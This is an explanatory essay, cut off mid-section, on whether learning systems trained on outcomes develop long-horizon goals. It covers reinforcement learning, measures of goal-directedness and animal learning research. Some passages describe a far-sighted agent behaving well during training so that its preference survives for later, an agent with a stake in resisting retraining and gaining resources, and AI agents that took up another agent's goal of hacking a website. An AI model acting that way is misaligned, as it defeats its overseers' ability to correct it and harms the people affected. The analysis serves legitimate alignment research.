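# Can a learning system that optimises for outcomes lack long-horizon goals?

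## What is being asked when we ask whether a learner has long-horizon goals?

In outcome-based learning, a system changes its behaviour according to the measured results of that behaviour. A video site adjusts its recommendations according to clicks. A laboratory rat presses a lever more often when food follows. AI companies score a language model's answers to problems and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This definition leaves open whether the system also comes to have goals of its own, and whether those goals reach far into the future. Both terms in "long-horizon goals" are ambiguous. A "goal" may be the purpose of the training or something inside the trained system, and "long-horizon" has at least three meanings.

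### A stamp collector in training

A computer program could buy and swap stamps on the internet and receive a *reward* each evening, a single number equal to the number of stamps it collected that day. This agent would learn by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each moment it observes something, such as the listings on an auction site and the money left in its account, and its *policy* turns the observation into an action, such as a bid. The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An *episode*, here one day, is the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward before it updates the policy.

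The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onward, and training tries to increase it. Where rewards arrive at several different times, designers usually give the later ones less weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. If the designer lengthens the episode to two days and counts each day as one step, the agent can buy five stamps a day from a dealer, for a return of 5 + 5γ. Or it can spend Monday writing to other collectors, get nothing that day and receive twelve stamps on Tuesday, for a return of 12γ. Writing letters gives the higher return when γ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At γ = 0.9, for example, it returns 10.8, compared with 9.5 for buying from the dealer. At γ = 0 the learner is *myopic*, meaning that training gives no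 weight to anything after the immediate reward. We can also read γ as a guess that the activity has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. A γ of 0.9 then suits an agent with about ten steps ahead of it.

The time span that counts as "immediate" depends on the length of a step. If a step lasts a day, even a myopic learner can earn its reward by following a plan that runs from morning to evening.

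*Policy-gradient* methods turn the return directly into a change in the network. In REINFORCE, a basic example, the agent runs its policy for a day, with some randomness in its choices, while the training program records each observation, each action and the return that followed. For every action, the program calculates which small change in the parameters would make that action more probable in that situation, then makes the change in proportion to the return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that if the return is negative, the same formula moves the parameters the other way and the action becomes less probable. The stamp agent's return is never negative, so every recorded action gets some upward push. But actions from a twelve-stamp day get a larger push than actions from a three-stamp day, and since probabilities must add up to one, the actions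 with the weaker push tend to become less probable. Many practical versions first subtract an estimate of the usual return, so that actions from a poor day get a downward push.

The method is crude because a clever bid and an idle click on the same good day both get credit for the stamps that came after them. The difference between the two shows up only with repetition over many days.

### What training increases and what the agent pursues

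The *training objective* is the quantity that the update rule tends to increase. For the stamp agent, this is the expected number of stamps per day. The objective is part of the training procedure, while a goal, if the trained agent has one, is part of the agent. The update formula has no term for that goal. It uses the number 7 and the record of what the agent observed and did.

The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between the problem a network is trained on and the goals it ends up with. Textbooks, including *Reinforcement Learning*, commonly describe the agent's goal as maximising the sum of expected rewards. This is fine as a statement of the mathematical problem, but the claim that the finished network has that goal is a hypothesis and may be false.

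In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give a working definition of an agent's goals. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The network need not contain a separate component that ranks outcomes, because the predictions and preferences may be implicit in its parameters. The next section discusses the problem of making such a definition precise enough to measure.

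Suppose four stamp agents each bring in seven stamps a day. The first is a bundle of learned responses that bids whenever a listing is cheap and about to close. The second predicts which bids will yield the most stamps by evening. The third predicts which bids will make its album largest over all time, which on an ordinary training day leads to the same bids. The fourth tries to make the evening's number as high as possible by any means. All four receive the same rewards, so we cannot tell from their rewards alone which one a training run has produced.

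*Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this ambiguity. It argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so shapes the computation that produces them, but does not thereby install a desire for reward. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching one object, and that object is the only red thing in sight, then training selects equally for reaching red things. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. For the stamp agent, that would mean pressing a button that raises the evening's number but adds no stamp to the album. The essay also predicts that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that care about reward above all else. That prediction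 needs evidence, but the distinction between objective and goal does not depend on whether it is true.

### Three horizons

The *feedback horizon* is the longest delay between an action and a consequence that training rewards or penalises. For the basic stamp agent it is a day, though the designer cannot settle this by calling a day an "episode". In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the unit a designer finds natural, such as one game of chess, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. Suppose that at the end of every month the designer deletes the agents with the thinnest albums and copies the others. Each reward still covers one day, but selection now responds to consequences up to a month away. The length of the training run also limits the feedback horizon. A run that lasts from January to July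 cannot have penalised an agent for neglecting anything more than six months away, because no update came late enough to reflect it.

The boundary is harder to draw when feedback depends on forecasts. On Monday evening, a human judge might score the agent by guessing how its purchases will affect the album next year. Carlsmith does not count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the update depends on the judge's guess and not on what actually happens to the album next year. The rest of this discussion follows that usage, so the feedback horizon remains short even though the feedback rewards behaviour that looks good for the long run.

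The *competence horizon* is how long a task the trained system can complete successfully. A widely used estimate is the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR (2026), the research organisation that introduced the measure, warns that it refers to an amount of human labour, not how long an AI can work alone. An AI that succeeds usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR put the language model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those figures date from early 2026. In November, Kinniment,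 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming harder as the models improved.

Such numbers depend heavily on the kind of task. METR puts the time horizon of another model from the same family at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The numbers also depend on the software around the model, which supplies its tools and manages its notes. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, this software often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and the same model completes longer tasks with better software. We wouldn't expect better note-taking software to give a model new goals. So even a very long competence horizon shows only what a system can do once something prompts it to act, not what it would pursue.

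A system's *goal horizon* is how far ahead an outcome can be and still lead the system to give up something now for it. An agent that passes up a stamp today because doing so will get it three next month has a goal horizon of at least a month. If training rewarded the agent only for what happened within each day, it has a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal concerning what happens after the period over which training rewards it. Goals can also be broad in ways other than time. Ngo and colleagues call a goal "broadly scoped" if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations.

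The stamp agent shows how these three horizons can differ. If it is rewarded daily and can do in one day a cataloguing and bidding job that would take a human dealer a month, its competence horizon is a month by the human-labour measure, but it may care about nothing past tonight's count. If the designer instead rewards it once a year for the size of its album, training might still produce an agent that buys any cheap stamp it sees and would never pass one up to do better next week. That agent might also lose track of any auction lasting more than an hour. Its feedback horizon would then be long and the other two short.

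The reverse case causes the most dispute. Carlsmith describes a model trained to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, which could in principle learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. The stamp agent with daily rewards could likewise have the goal of the largest possible album a century from now. It could have that goal and still be very bad at pursuing it, for example because it forgets by noon which letters it sent that morning. How often such combinations arise is an empirical question that the definitions leave open, and the horizons may well tend to lengthen together.

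### Two claims and their counterexamples

People sometimes give one of two absolute answers to the title question. One is that outcome-based learners must develop lasting goals. The other is that learners must lack such goals if they receive only local feedback, meaning feedback that reflects only the near consequences of an action or only one narrow task. These answers cannot both be true, because learners with only local feedback exist and would have to both have and lack lasting goals. But both answers could be false, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence for the other.

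A counterexample to "must develop" would be a system that was clearly shaped by measured outcomes, does its task well and has no lasting objective. Suppose a stamp-collecting agent has improved over months of evening rewards and is offered the chance to give up one stamp today for fifty next year. If it understands and believes the offer but still refuses, and generally refuses similar bargains, it is at least a good candidate. An agent too simple to understand the offer would also refute the claim as stated, provided that outcomes really had improved its behaviour. But a defender could retreat to the narrower claim that *sufficiently capable* learners must develop lasting goals, which only a capable agent could refute.

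A counterexample to the "must lack" claim would be an agent that receives only local feedback but accepts a loss today for the sake of next year's album. Anyone who offers one has to check the training procedure for hidden longer-range feedback, such as the monthly deletion of agents with thin albums. They also have to show that the agent accepts the loss because of the distant result. An agent that learned to write letters every Monday may go on writing them after the replies have stopped, so its letters are no sign of a plan for the future. Where the goal came from matters less. Suppose the agent picked up an ambition to own a great album from reading human writing, before its first evening reward, and the rewards then left that ambition in place. The agent would still be a counterexample even though local feedback did not create its goal, because the claim is that local feedback prevents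 such goals.

Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce agents with another goal, and that this goal can extend past anything the process responded to. *Reward is not the optimization target* observes that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet Carlsmith points out that some people try to affect what happens a trillion years from now. It is uncertain how far the analogy carries over to neural networks, because gradient updates and natural selection work differently.

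Even if both absolute claims are false, we can still ask how likely long-horizon goals are. Carlsmith asks whether we should *expect* models to have goals that extend beyond the period training pressures them to care about. A single counterexample can refute a claim about what must happen, but it is little evidence of what a typical training run will produce.

### Why the answer matters

A system with lasting goals has more reason to gain resources and avoid correction than a system without them. Ngo and colleagues start from the idea, known as instrumental convergence, that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has a reason to stay switched on only until the coffee arrives. If the stamp agent's goal is to have the largest album a century from now, money, influence over people and staying switched on are useful to it for the whole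 century. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, since it might stop collecting if it were retrained.

The same authors apply this to training. Suppose the stamp agent has come to value only triangular stamps, while its reward counts stamps of every shape. If it plans only for today, it passes up square stamps and earns less, and training keeps modifying it until it collects them too. If it plans over years and understands that it is in training, it has a reason to collect every shape for now, because high reward leaves its preference largely intact and it can collect only triangular stamps later. Training would therefore tend to correct this preference in the short-sighted agent but not in the far-sighted one.

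That argument depends on the agent knowing a good deal about its own situation and having the skill to act on that knowledge. A short goal horizon also doesn't make a system safe, because an agent concerned only with tonight's total may still steal stamps this afternoon. But it has no reason of its own to behave well for months while it waits for a better opportunity.

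## How can goal-directedness be defined and measured?

Ngo and colleagues define goals by how a policy selects its behaviour. Nobody can see that selection process from outside, so anyone applying their definition needs an observable sign that a system has a goal.

Four simple systems are useful for testing a proposed sign of goal-directedness. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A ball rolls down a hill. A chess program looks several moves ahead and plays the move that leads to the best positions. A lookup table lists the move this program would choose in every possible chess position. The table would be far too large to build, but it would play the same moves as the program, without looking ahead. Most people would say the chess program has a goal in some sense and the ball has none, but the thermostat and the table are harder to classify.

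### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this was vague and used examples to sharpen it. A clock moves in an orderly way and its designer had a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but it can equally well fire at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target has a purpose built into the way it works.

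The torpedo uses negative feedback, responding to the remaining error in its course by steering to reduce it. A thermostat does the same with the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature. The ball fails an earlier requirement, because Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve purpose for objects that supply the energy for their own movements and class a thrown object, which the ball resembles, as passive. The chess program qualifies because each new position on the board changes its play. The lookup table also qualifies, because an account that considers only inputs and outputs has to treat it and the program alike.

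Rosenblueth and colleagues also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it needs. An amoeba moves towards a source's current position, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes two predictions, one of the target's path and one of the stone's. These grades count the things a system has to anticipate and don't measure its goal horizon, since the cat may care about nothing beyond the next few seconds.

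Feedback is also an awkward criterion for long-range goals. An agent aiming at an album that will exist in a century can't receive signals from it today, so it has to rely on a forecast. A collector can also spend years hunting for a stamp that nobody ever printed, and a stamp that doesn't exist can't provide feedback.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel and others used two outward signs of goal-directedness. *Persistence* means that a system keeps heading for its goal when something pushes it off course. *Plasticity* means that it can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. The thermostat is persistent because it keeps the heater on for longer if someone opens a window. It has little plasticity because it has no other way to warm the room if the heater breaks. The chess program is both highly persistent and highly plastic.

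A ball in a smooth bowl also returns to the bottom after any push and from any point on the side. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. Cold weather can arrive whether or not a heater works, but pushing the ball up the side of the bowl determines, by the law of gravity, the force that brings it back.

A more practical test is whether a system can go around an obstacle. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes this as moving temporarily further from the goal to get closer to it later, and compares it with delayed gratification. The ball stops in the first hollow on the hillside because it would have to roll uphill to get out, whereas the chess program will give up its queen to force checkmate three moves later.

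The lookup table gives up its queen too, and no game of ordinary chess could distinguish it from the program, so we have to change the task. If knights now move like bishops, the program finds new ways to win once someone gives it the new rules, while the table keeps giving moves that suited the old ones. Psychologists run a related test on animals by making a food reward unwanted. From here on, *goal-directed* means choosing actions because of what they lead to, and changing them when the route to the result changes. By that standard, the program is goal-directed and the table is not.

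### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. When we take the *intentional stance* towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics.

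*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a thrown stone follows, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the path. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short and predict the same things. The game-playing example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. This network picks strong moves from the current position alone, without the search that the full program also uses. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and works well.

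By the same reasoning, the chess lookup table has a goal. Treating it as having one is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict its next move in an ordinary game, but would mislead anyone who wants to know what it will do if the rules change.

The stance has become more useful as AI systems have begun to act on their own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Such an event is hard to describe without mentioning goals.

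But several goals may predict an agent's behaviour equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that on Dennett's account many intentional interpretations can be valid at once, as long as each predicts successfully in its own context. For example, a goal about how many stamps an agent gets tonight and a goal about its all-time collection predict its ordinary bids equally well.

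### Coherence arguments and the triviality objection

Another approach starts from consistent preferences. Suppose a collector prefers a blue stamp to a green one, a red stamp to a blue one and a green stamp to a red one, and will pay a penny for each exchange. Starting with the green stamp, the collector trades for the blue, then the red, then the green again, and ends up with the original stamp and three pence less. *Coherence arguments* generalise this example. According to Shah's summary in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

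The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no cyclic preferences like the collector's, ignores any part that two lotteries share when comparing them, and treats no outcome as infinitely better than another. Then we can assign each outcome x a number u(x), its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the larger expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability of x.

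Some people have concluded from this that we should expect advanced AI systems to be coherent, because incoherent preferences put an agent at a disadvantage whatever it cares about. A coherent system maximises expected utility, which sounds like pursuing a goal.

Shah's objection is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The trick is to let utility depend on the entire history of what happens, including the system's own actions. For any system, define

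U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the system would take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Any system can be described as maximising a utility function, because we can define one that ranks whatever the system does highest. A ball rolling down a hill maximises a function that gives 1 to rolling down the hill, and a collector who pays to go round in circles maximises a function that ranks going round in circles first. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any observed history is consistent with coherence, so coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

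Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still creates a pressure toward such behavior. For example, a collector who cares about both stamps and money loses money by having circular preferences, and has a reason to fix them after noticing the loss. But the pressure acts only on a system that already cares about something like money, and only if the system or its training responds to the loss. The coherence theorems therefore do not show that outcome-based learning must produce lasting goals, although Grace may be right about the pressure on systems that already have some.

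A definition can avoid the triviality by restricting which goals it allows. For example, utility might be allowed to depend only on which stamp the collector ends up with and how much money is left, with more money always being better. No such utility function fits the collector who pays for a series of trades that leads back to the original stamp. A definition can also compare the goal hypothesis with a rival explanation of the same behaviour. The formal measures of goal-directedness use one or both of these methods.

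### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the two stances into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that maps what a system observes directly to what it does. An *agent* hypothesis names something the system is trying to achieve and predicts that it will mostly take the best available action. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

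P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over the agent hypotheses, and M_d is the same probability averaged over the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent hypotheses numbered only four, one for each balloon, and all allowed for some mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, measured in units of information called *nats*, so a lower number means a better prediction.

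| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct trip favours the agent explanation by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip favours it more strongly, by 11.49 nats, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction rule predicted the long path badly. An agent can therefore be quite incompetent and still show that it has a goal.

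These results depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. The figure of 30.3 for the triangle that changed balloons assumes that an agent can switch goals. Without that option, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the method classifies the triangle as a device. The wall-following triangle might also have looked more like an agent if the possible goals had included "avoid walls". The method gives the random walk a 92% probability of being a device, mainly because it has no third category for behaviour that neither explanation predicts well.

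Under this approach, the ball is a device and the thermostat remains ambiguous. The chess program looks like an agent, and so does the lookup table, because its description as a device would be enormous. But if a device may be any computer program, a planning program with a chess goal written into it is also a device, and its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planner. The advantage of the agent hypothesis therefore can't exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need, which reduces the problem but requires the observer to choose the penalty too.

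### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a simpler rival, a system that acts at random. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is the best gain in log-likelihood from predicting a policy as noisily optimal for some utility function rather than as uniformly random. For a policy π and a utility function U, in the standard setting where a system sees the current state and picks one of n actions at each step,

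MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E_π is the average over what happens when the policy π chooses the actions. The number β sets how reliably the noisily optimal policy, π_β, picks the better actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β approaches infinity it stops making mistakes. For a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). In a longer task, the value of an action also includes what a noisily optimal agent could expect to gain later.

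This kind of noise is justified because the resulting model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, the model is the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, and give the cheese a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The noisily optimal policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.9 when β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Its average log-likelihood is then

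0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.

A random guess has a log probability of ln ½ = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693, so the gain is ln 2 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses by chance scores 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, as in the original example, scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

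Doubling every utility does not change the goal-directedness score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. A utility function that is the same for every outcome also scores 0, since it predicts only random behaviour. But the score adds up over decisions, so a high total may just mean a long task. For example, ten separate choices at 90% give about 3.7 nats.

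MEG deals with Shah's objection by restricting what utility may depend on. If utility could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. The user therefore has to choose other variables, such as the state of the world. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless, because the text is its action.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid where the true reward was known. The agent had to walk from one corner to another beside a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The researchers made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and calculated an optimal policy for each version. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving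 it is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it.

A search for the utility function that best explained each policy gave scores that stayed between 32 and 36. The policies for wide goals always went to the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted their behaviour better than the reward that had defined the policies. Even when a policy performs perfectly, then, a narrower goal than the training objective can explain its behaviour better. The search was imperfect, since with one goal square it found a utility function that scored only 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8.

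MEG gives high scores easily on the four test systems. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum score for keeping the room near its setting. The ball also gets the maximum score for losing height, if we treat its direction at each point as a choice, because always rolling downhill is very different from moving at random. The comparison with devices excludes the ball only because it uses a stronger rival explanation than random movement. Neither method can distinguish the chess program from the table.

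### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask what kind of process would be likely to produce a given policy. They generate policies in three ways. The first picks actions at random. The second assigns random rewards to every state or transition and finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. The third assigns substantial rewards to only a few states or transitions. A policy that does well on such *sparse* rewards usually has to go many steps without reward, so it needs to look further ahead. Sparse rewards are also simpler, in the sense that they take less space to write down than the elaborate functions in Shah's objection.

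Goal-directedness is then the probability of the policy under a more goal-directed process for generating policies, divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which process a policy came from. If the training examples come equally from both processes and the classifier gives probability p to the more goal-directed one, the ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

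In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature for classifying policies as optimised or random was how often their actions left the system in the same state. Optimised policies did this less often and kept more options open. But in these environments the classifiers could not adequately distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread throughout the environment, which is the distinction that concerns looking ahead.

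A different classifier did separate them in a simulated taxi game. Xu and Rivera then altered 70 to 80 actions in some taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. They count this as evidence against their classifiers, and it suggests that the ratings measure something other than sensible pursuit of a goal.

They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from its errors on every token, the small pieces into which language models divide text, and another from a single random token in each answer. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of training from the models' internal activity, and it still worked on models trained on a second set of problems. This shows that the density of the training signal detectably changes a model's internal activity, but it falls far short of showing that a model trained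 on one token per answer is more goal-directed.

The measure has a deeper problem for questions about horizon. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that myopic policies will score low, because many policies take the same immediately rewarding action and any one of them is therefore unlikely to be drawn. If that is right, the measure makes looking ahead part of what it means to have a goal. A stamp agent that plans skilfully for tonight would score lower because it doesn't care about later days. We could not then use the score to find out whether goal-directed systems can have short horizons, because the definition would already have settled much of the answer.

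### Candidate goals, test situations and time

All of these measures require someone to supply a goal or a class of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this choice cannot be made objectively. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece or any piece, and it might or might not still go if it could only claim the cheese now and eat it later. These are slightly different goals, and no general method distinguishes them. They also describe a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so acting at random is as good as any plan. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system.

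It is hard to dispute that the measurement depends on the observer's choices, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. But the measurement need not be arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals and the situations will calculate the same score, and they can test whether one goal predicts behaviour better than another in situations where the two goals lead to different predictions.

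The choice of situations matters just as much. MEG averages over the situations a policy brings about, so two policies that differ only in their first move can reach different situations and get very different scores. A goal that predicts a policy's behaviour well in familiar situations may fail to predict it in new ones.

A measure of goal-directedness must also account for ability, since a system may have a goal but be unable to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that first estimates what a language model can do in controlled settings and then calculates the best it could achieve with those abilities. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the results from Everitt and colleagues show that goal-directedness is measurably distinct from performance.

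We can't infer an agent's goal horizon from a high score on one task. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues helps explain why. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the agent must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow's state as for any goal about next week. This is because we can assign each possible state tomorrow the average utility that will follow from it next week, which gives a utility function about tomorrow that ranks all policies in the same way. Signs of a goal about next week can therefore appear by tomorrow, but we can't distinguish them from signs of a goal about tomorrow's state.

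Suppose the stamp agent can buy a cheap stamp or do nothing, and it always buys. The goals "most stamps tonight" and "largest album next year" both predict this perfectly, so each scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Now suppose the agent can also, in a separate choice, trade one stamp today for fifty next year, and it always does. Over the two choices together, "largest album next year" scores 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, the maximum. "Most stamps tonight" scores 0, because it predicts one choice correctly and the other incorrectly, each by a margin of one stamp, so no value of β makes its predictions better than guessing.

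This doesn't contradict the theorem, because tonight's count leaves out the dealer's promise of fifty stamps. If we include the promise in tonight's state, a goal about tonight also scores 1.39. We would need another test, perhaps with a dealer known to break promises, to find out whether the agent values the promise or the stamps.

Some evaluators include time span in their scores for goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that gives a system 0 for purpose if its behaviour is purely reactive, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and 2 if it maintains goals within a single context or over a short horizon. This scale combines how firmly a system holds a goal with how far ahead the goal extends, but the two can vary independently. For example, an agent whose goal concerns only how many stamps it has tonight might still resist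 every distraction.

Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists them: the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments at will, and the agent maximises utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, which is one reason some researchers also look for signs of goals inside the network.

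## Can outcomes shape behaviour without giving the learner a goal?

Psychologists have studied this question in animals since the 1890s. Animals are well suited to these studies because an experimenter can make a food worthless to a rat and then see whether the rat keeps working for it.

### The law of effect

Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat turned a button or pulled a loop. A cat would claw and push at everything until it happened to open the door and reach the food outside. Over many trials it escaped faster and faster. Thorndike explained this learning by the *law of effect* in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection.

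On Thorndike's account, the cat forms a bond between a situation and a response. Food strengthens the bond without becoming part of it, so the cat need not expect food or think of it while turning the button. Thorndike denied that being in difficulty in itself tends to make an animal act to end it. He also denied that the idea of an act's result can produce the act without past learning. He thought the law of effect and a second law, that repetition also strengthens bonds, accounted for all learning.

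The word "satisfaction" could reintroduce a goal. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep, which sounds a lot like wanting. To explain it mechanically, he guessed that each nerve cell strengthens the connections that favour its own life processes and weakens the others. What satisfies an animal can therefore differ from what is good for it, and he gave morphine addiction as an example.

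This kind of learning also has a short feedback horizon. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning the button opens the door after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He said a cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never in the fourth. He added that an electric shock has little or no effect on an act if it arrives ten or twenty seconds later.

### Selection without foresight

B. F. Skinner studied *operant conditioning*, his term for the process in which the consequences of a response change how often an animal makes it. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), he compared this process with natural selection. Organisms vary and some variants leave more offspring, and similarly an animal's behaviour varies and some of it has consequences that strengthen it. An experimenter can build up a complicated response by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it, much as evolution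 builds a complicated organ through a series of simpler ones.

Only past consequences shape traits in natural selection or behaviour in operant conditioning. A species has eyes because some of its ancestors could see better and left more descendants, not in order to see better. Skinner likewise argued that the consequences of operant behaviour "are not what the behavior is now for" and only resemble the consequences that shaped it. In his view, rewards change a person, who then behaves differently. He objected to the idea that people store a record of past rewards and look it up when they decide what to do.

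This argument gives good reason to think that a selection process need not have a purpose, but much weaker reason to think that its products have none. Natural selection has no aim, but it produced people who save for their old age. Reinforcement might likewise strengthen whatever causes a rat to press a lever, which in some rats might be a thought about food.

Skinner pointed out that once food and sexual contact had become rewarding in themselves, animals could learn to eat unhealthy foods and to behave sexually in ways unrelated to procreation. Staddon, in *Behavior–Evolution Parallels*, considers Skinner's use of the Darwinian comparison rather superficial and thinks its main lesson is the importance of variation. Selection can only strengthen what already occurs, so whether reward produces a planner depends partly on whether the animal can plan at all.

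Skinner wrote that selection by consequences "prepares only for a future like the selecting past", in a passage reproduced on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page. An experimenter can exploit this weakness by making a rat stop wanting the food. If the rat has only a bond between the lever and pressing it, it should be unprepared for that change.

### Making the reward worthless

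*Outcome devaluation* creates such a day. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used the following steps:

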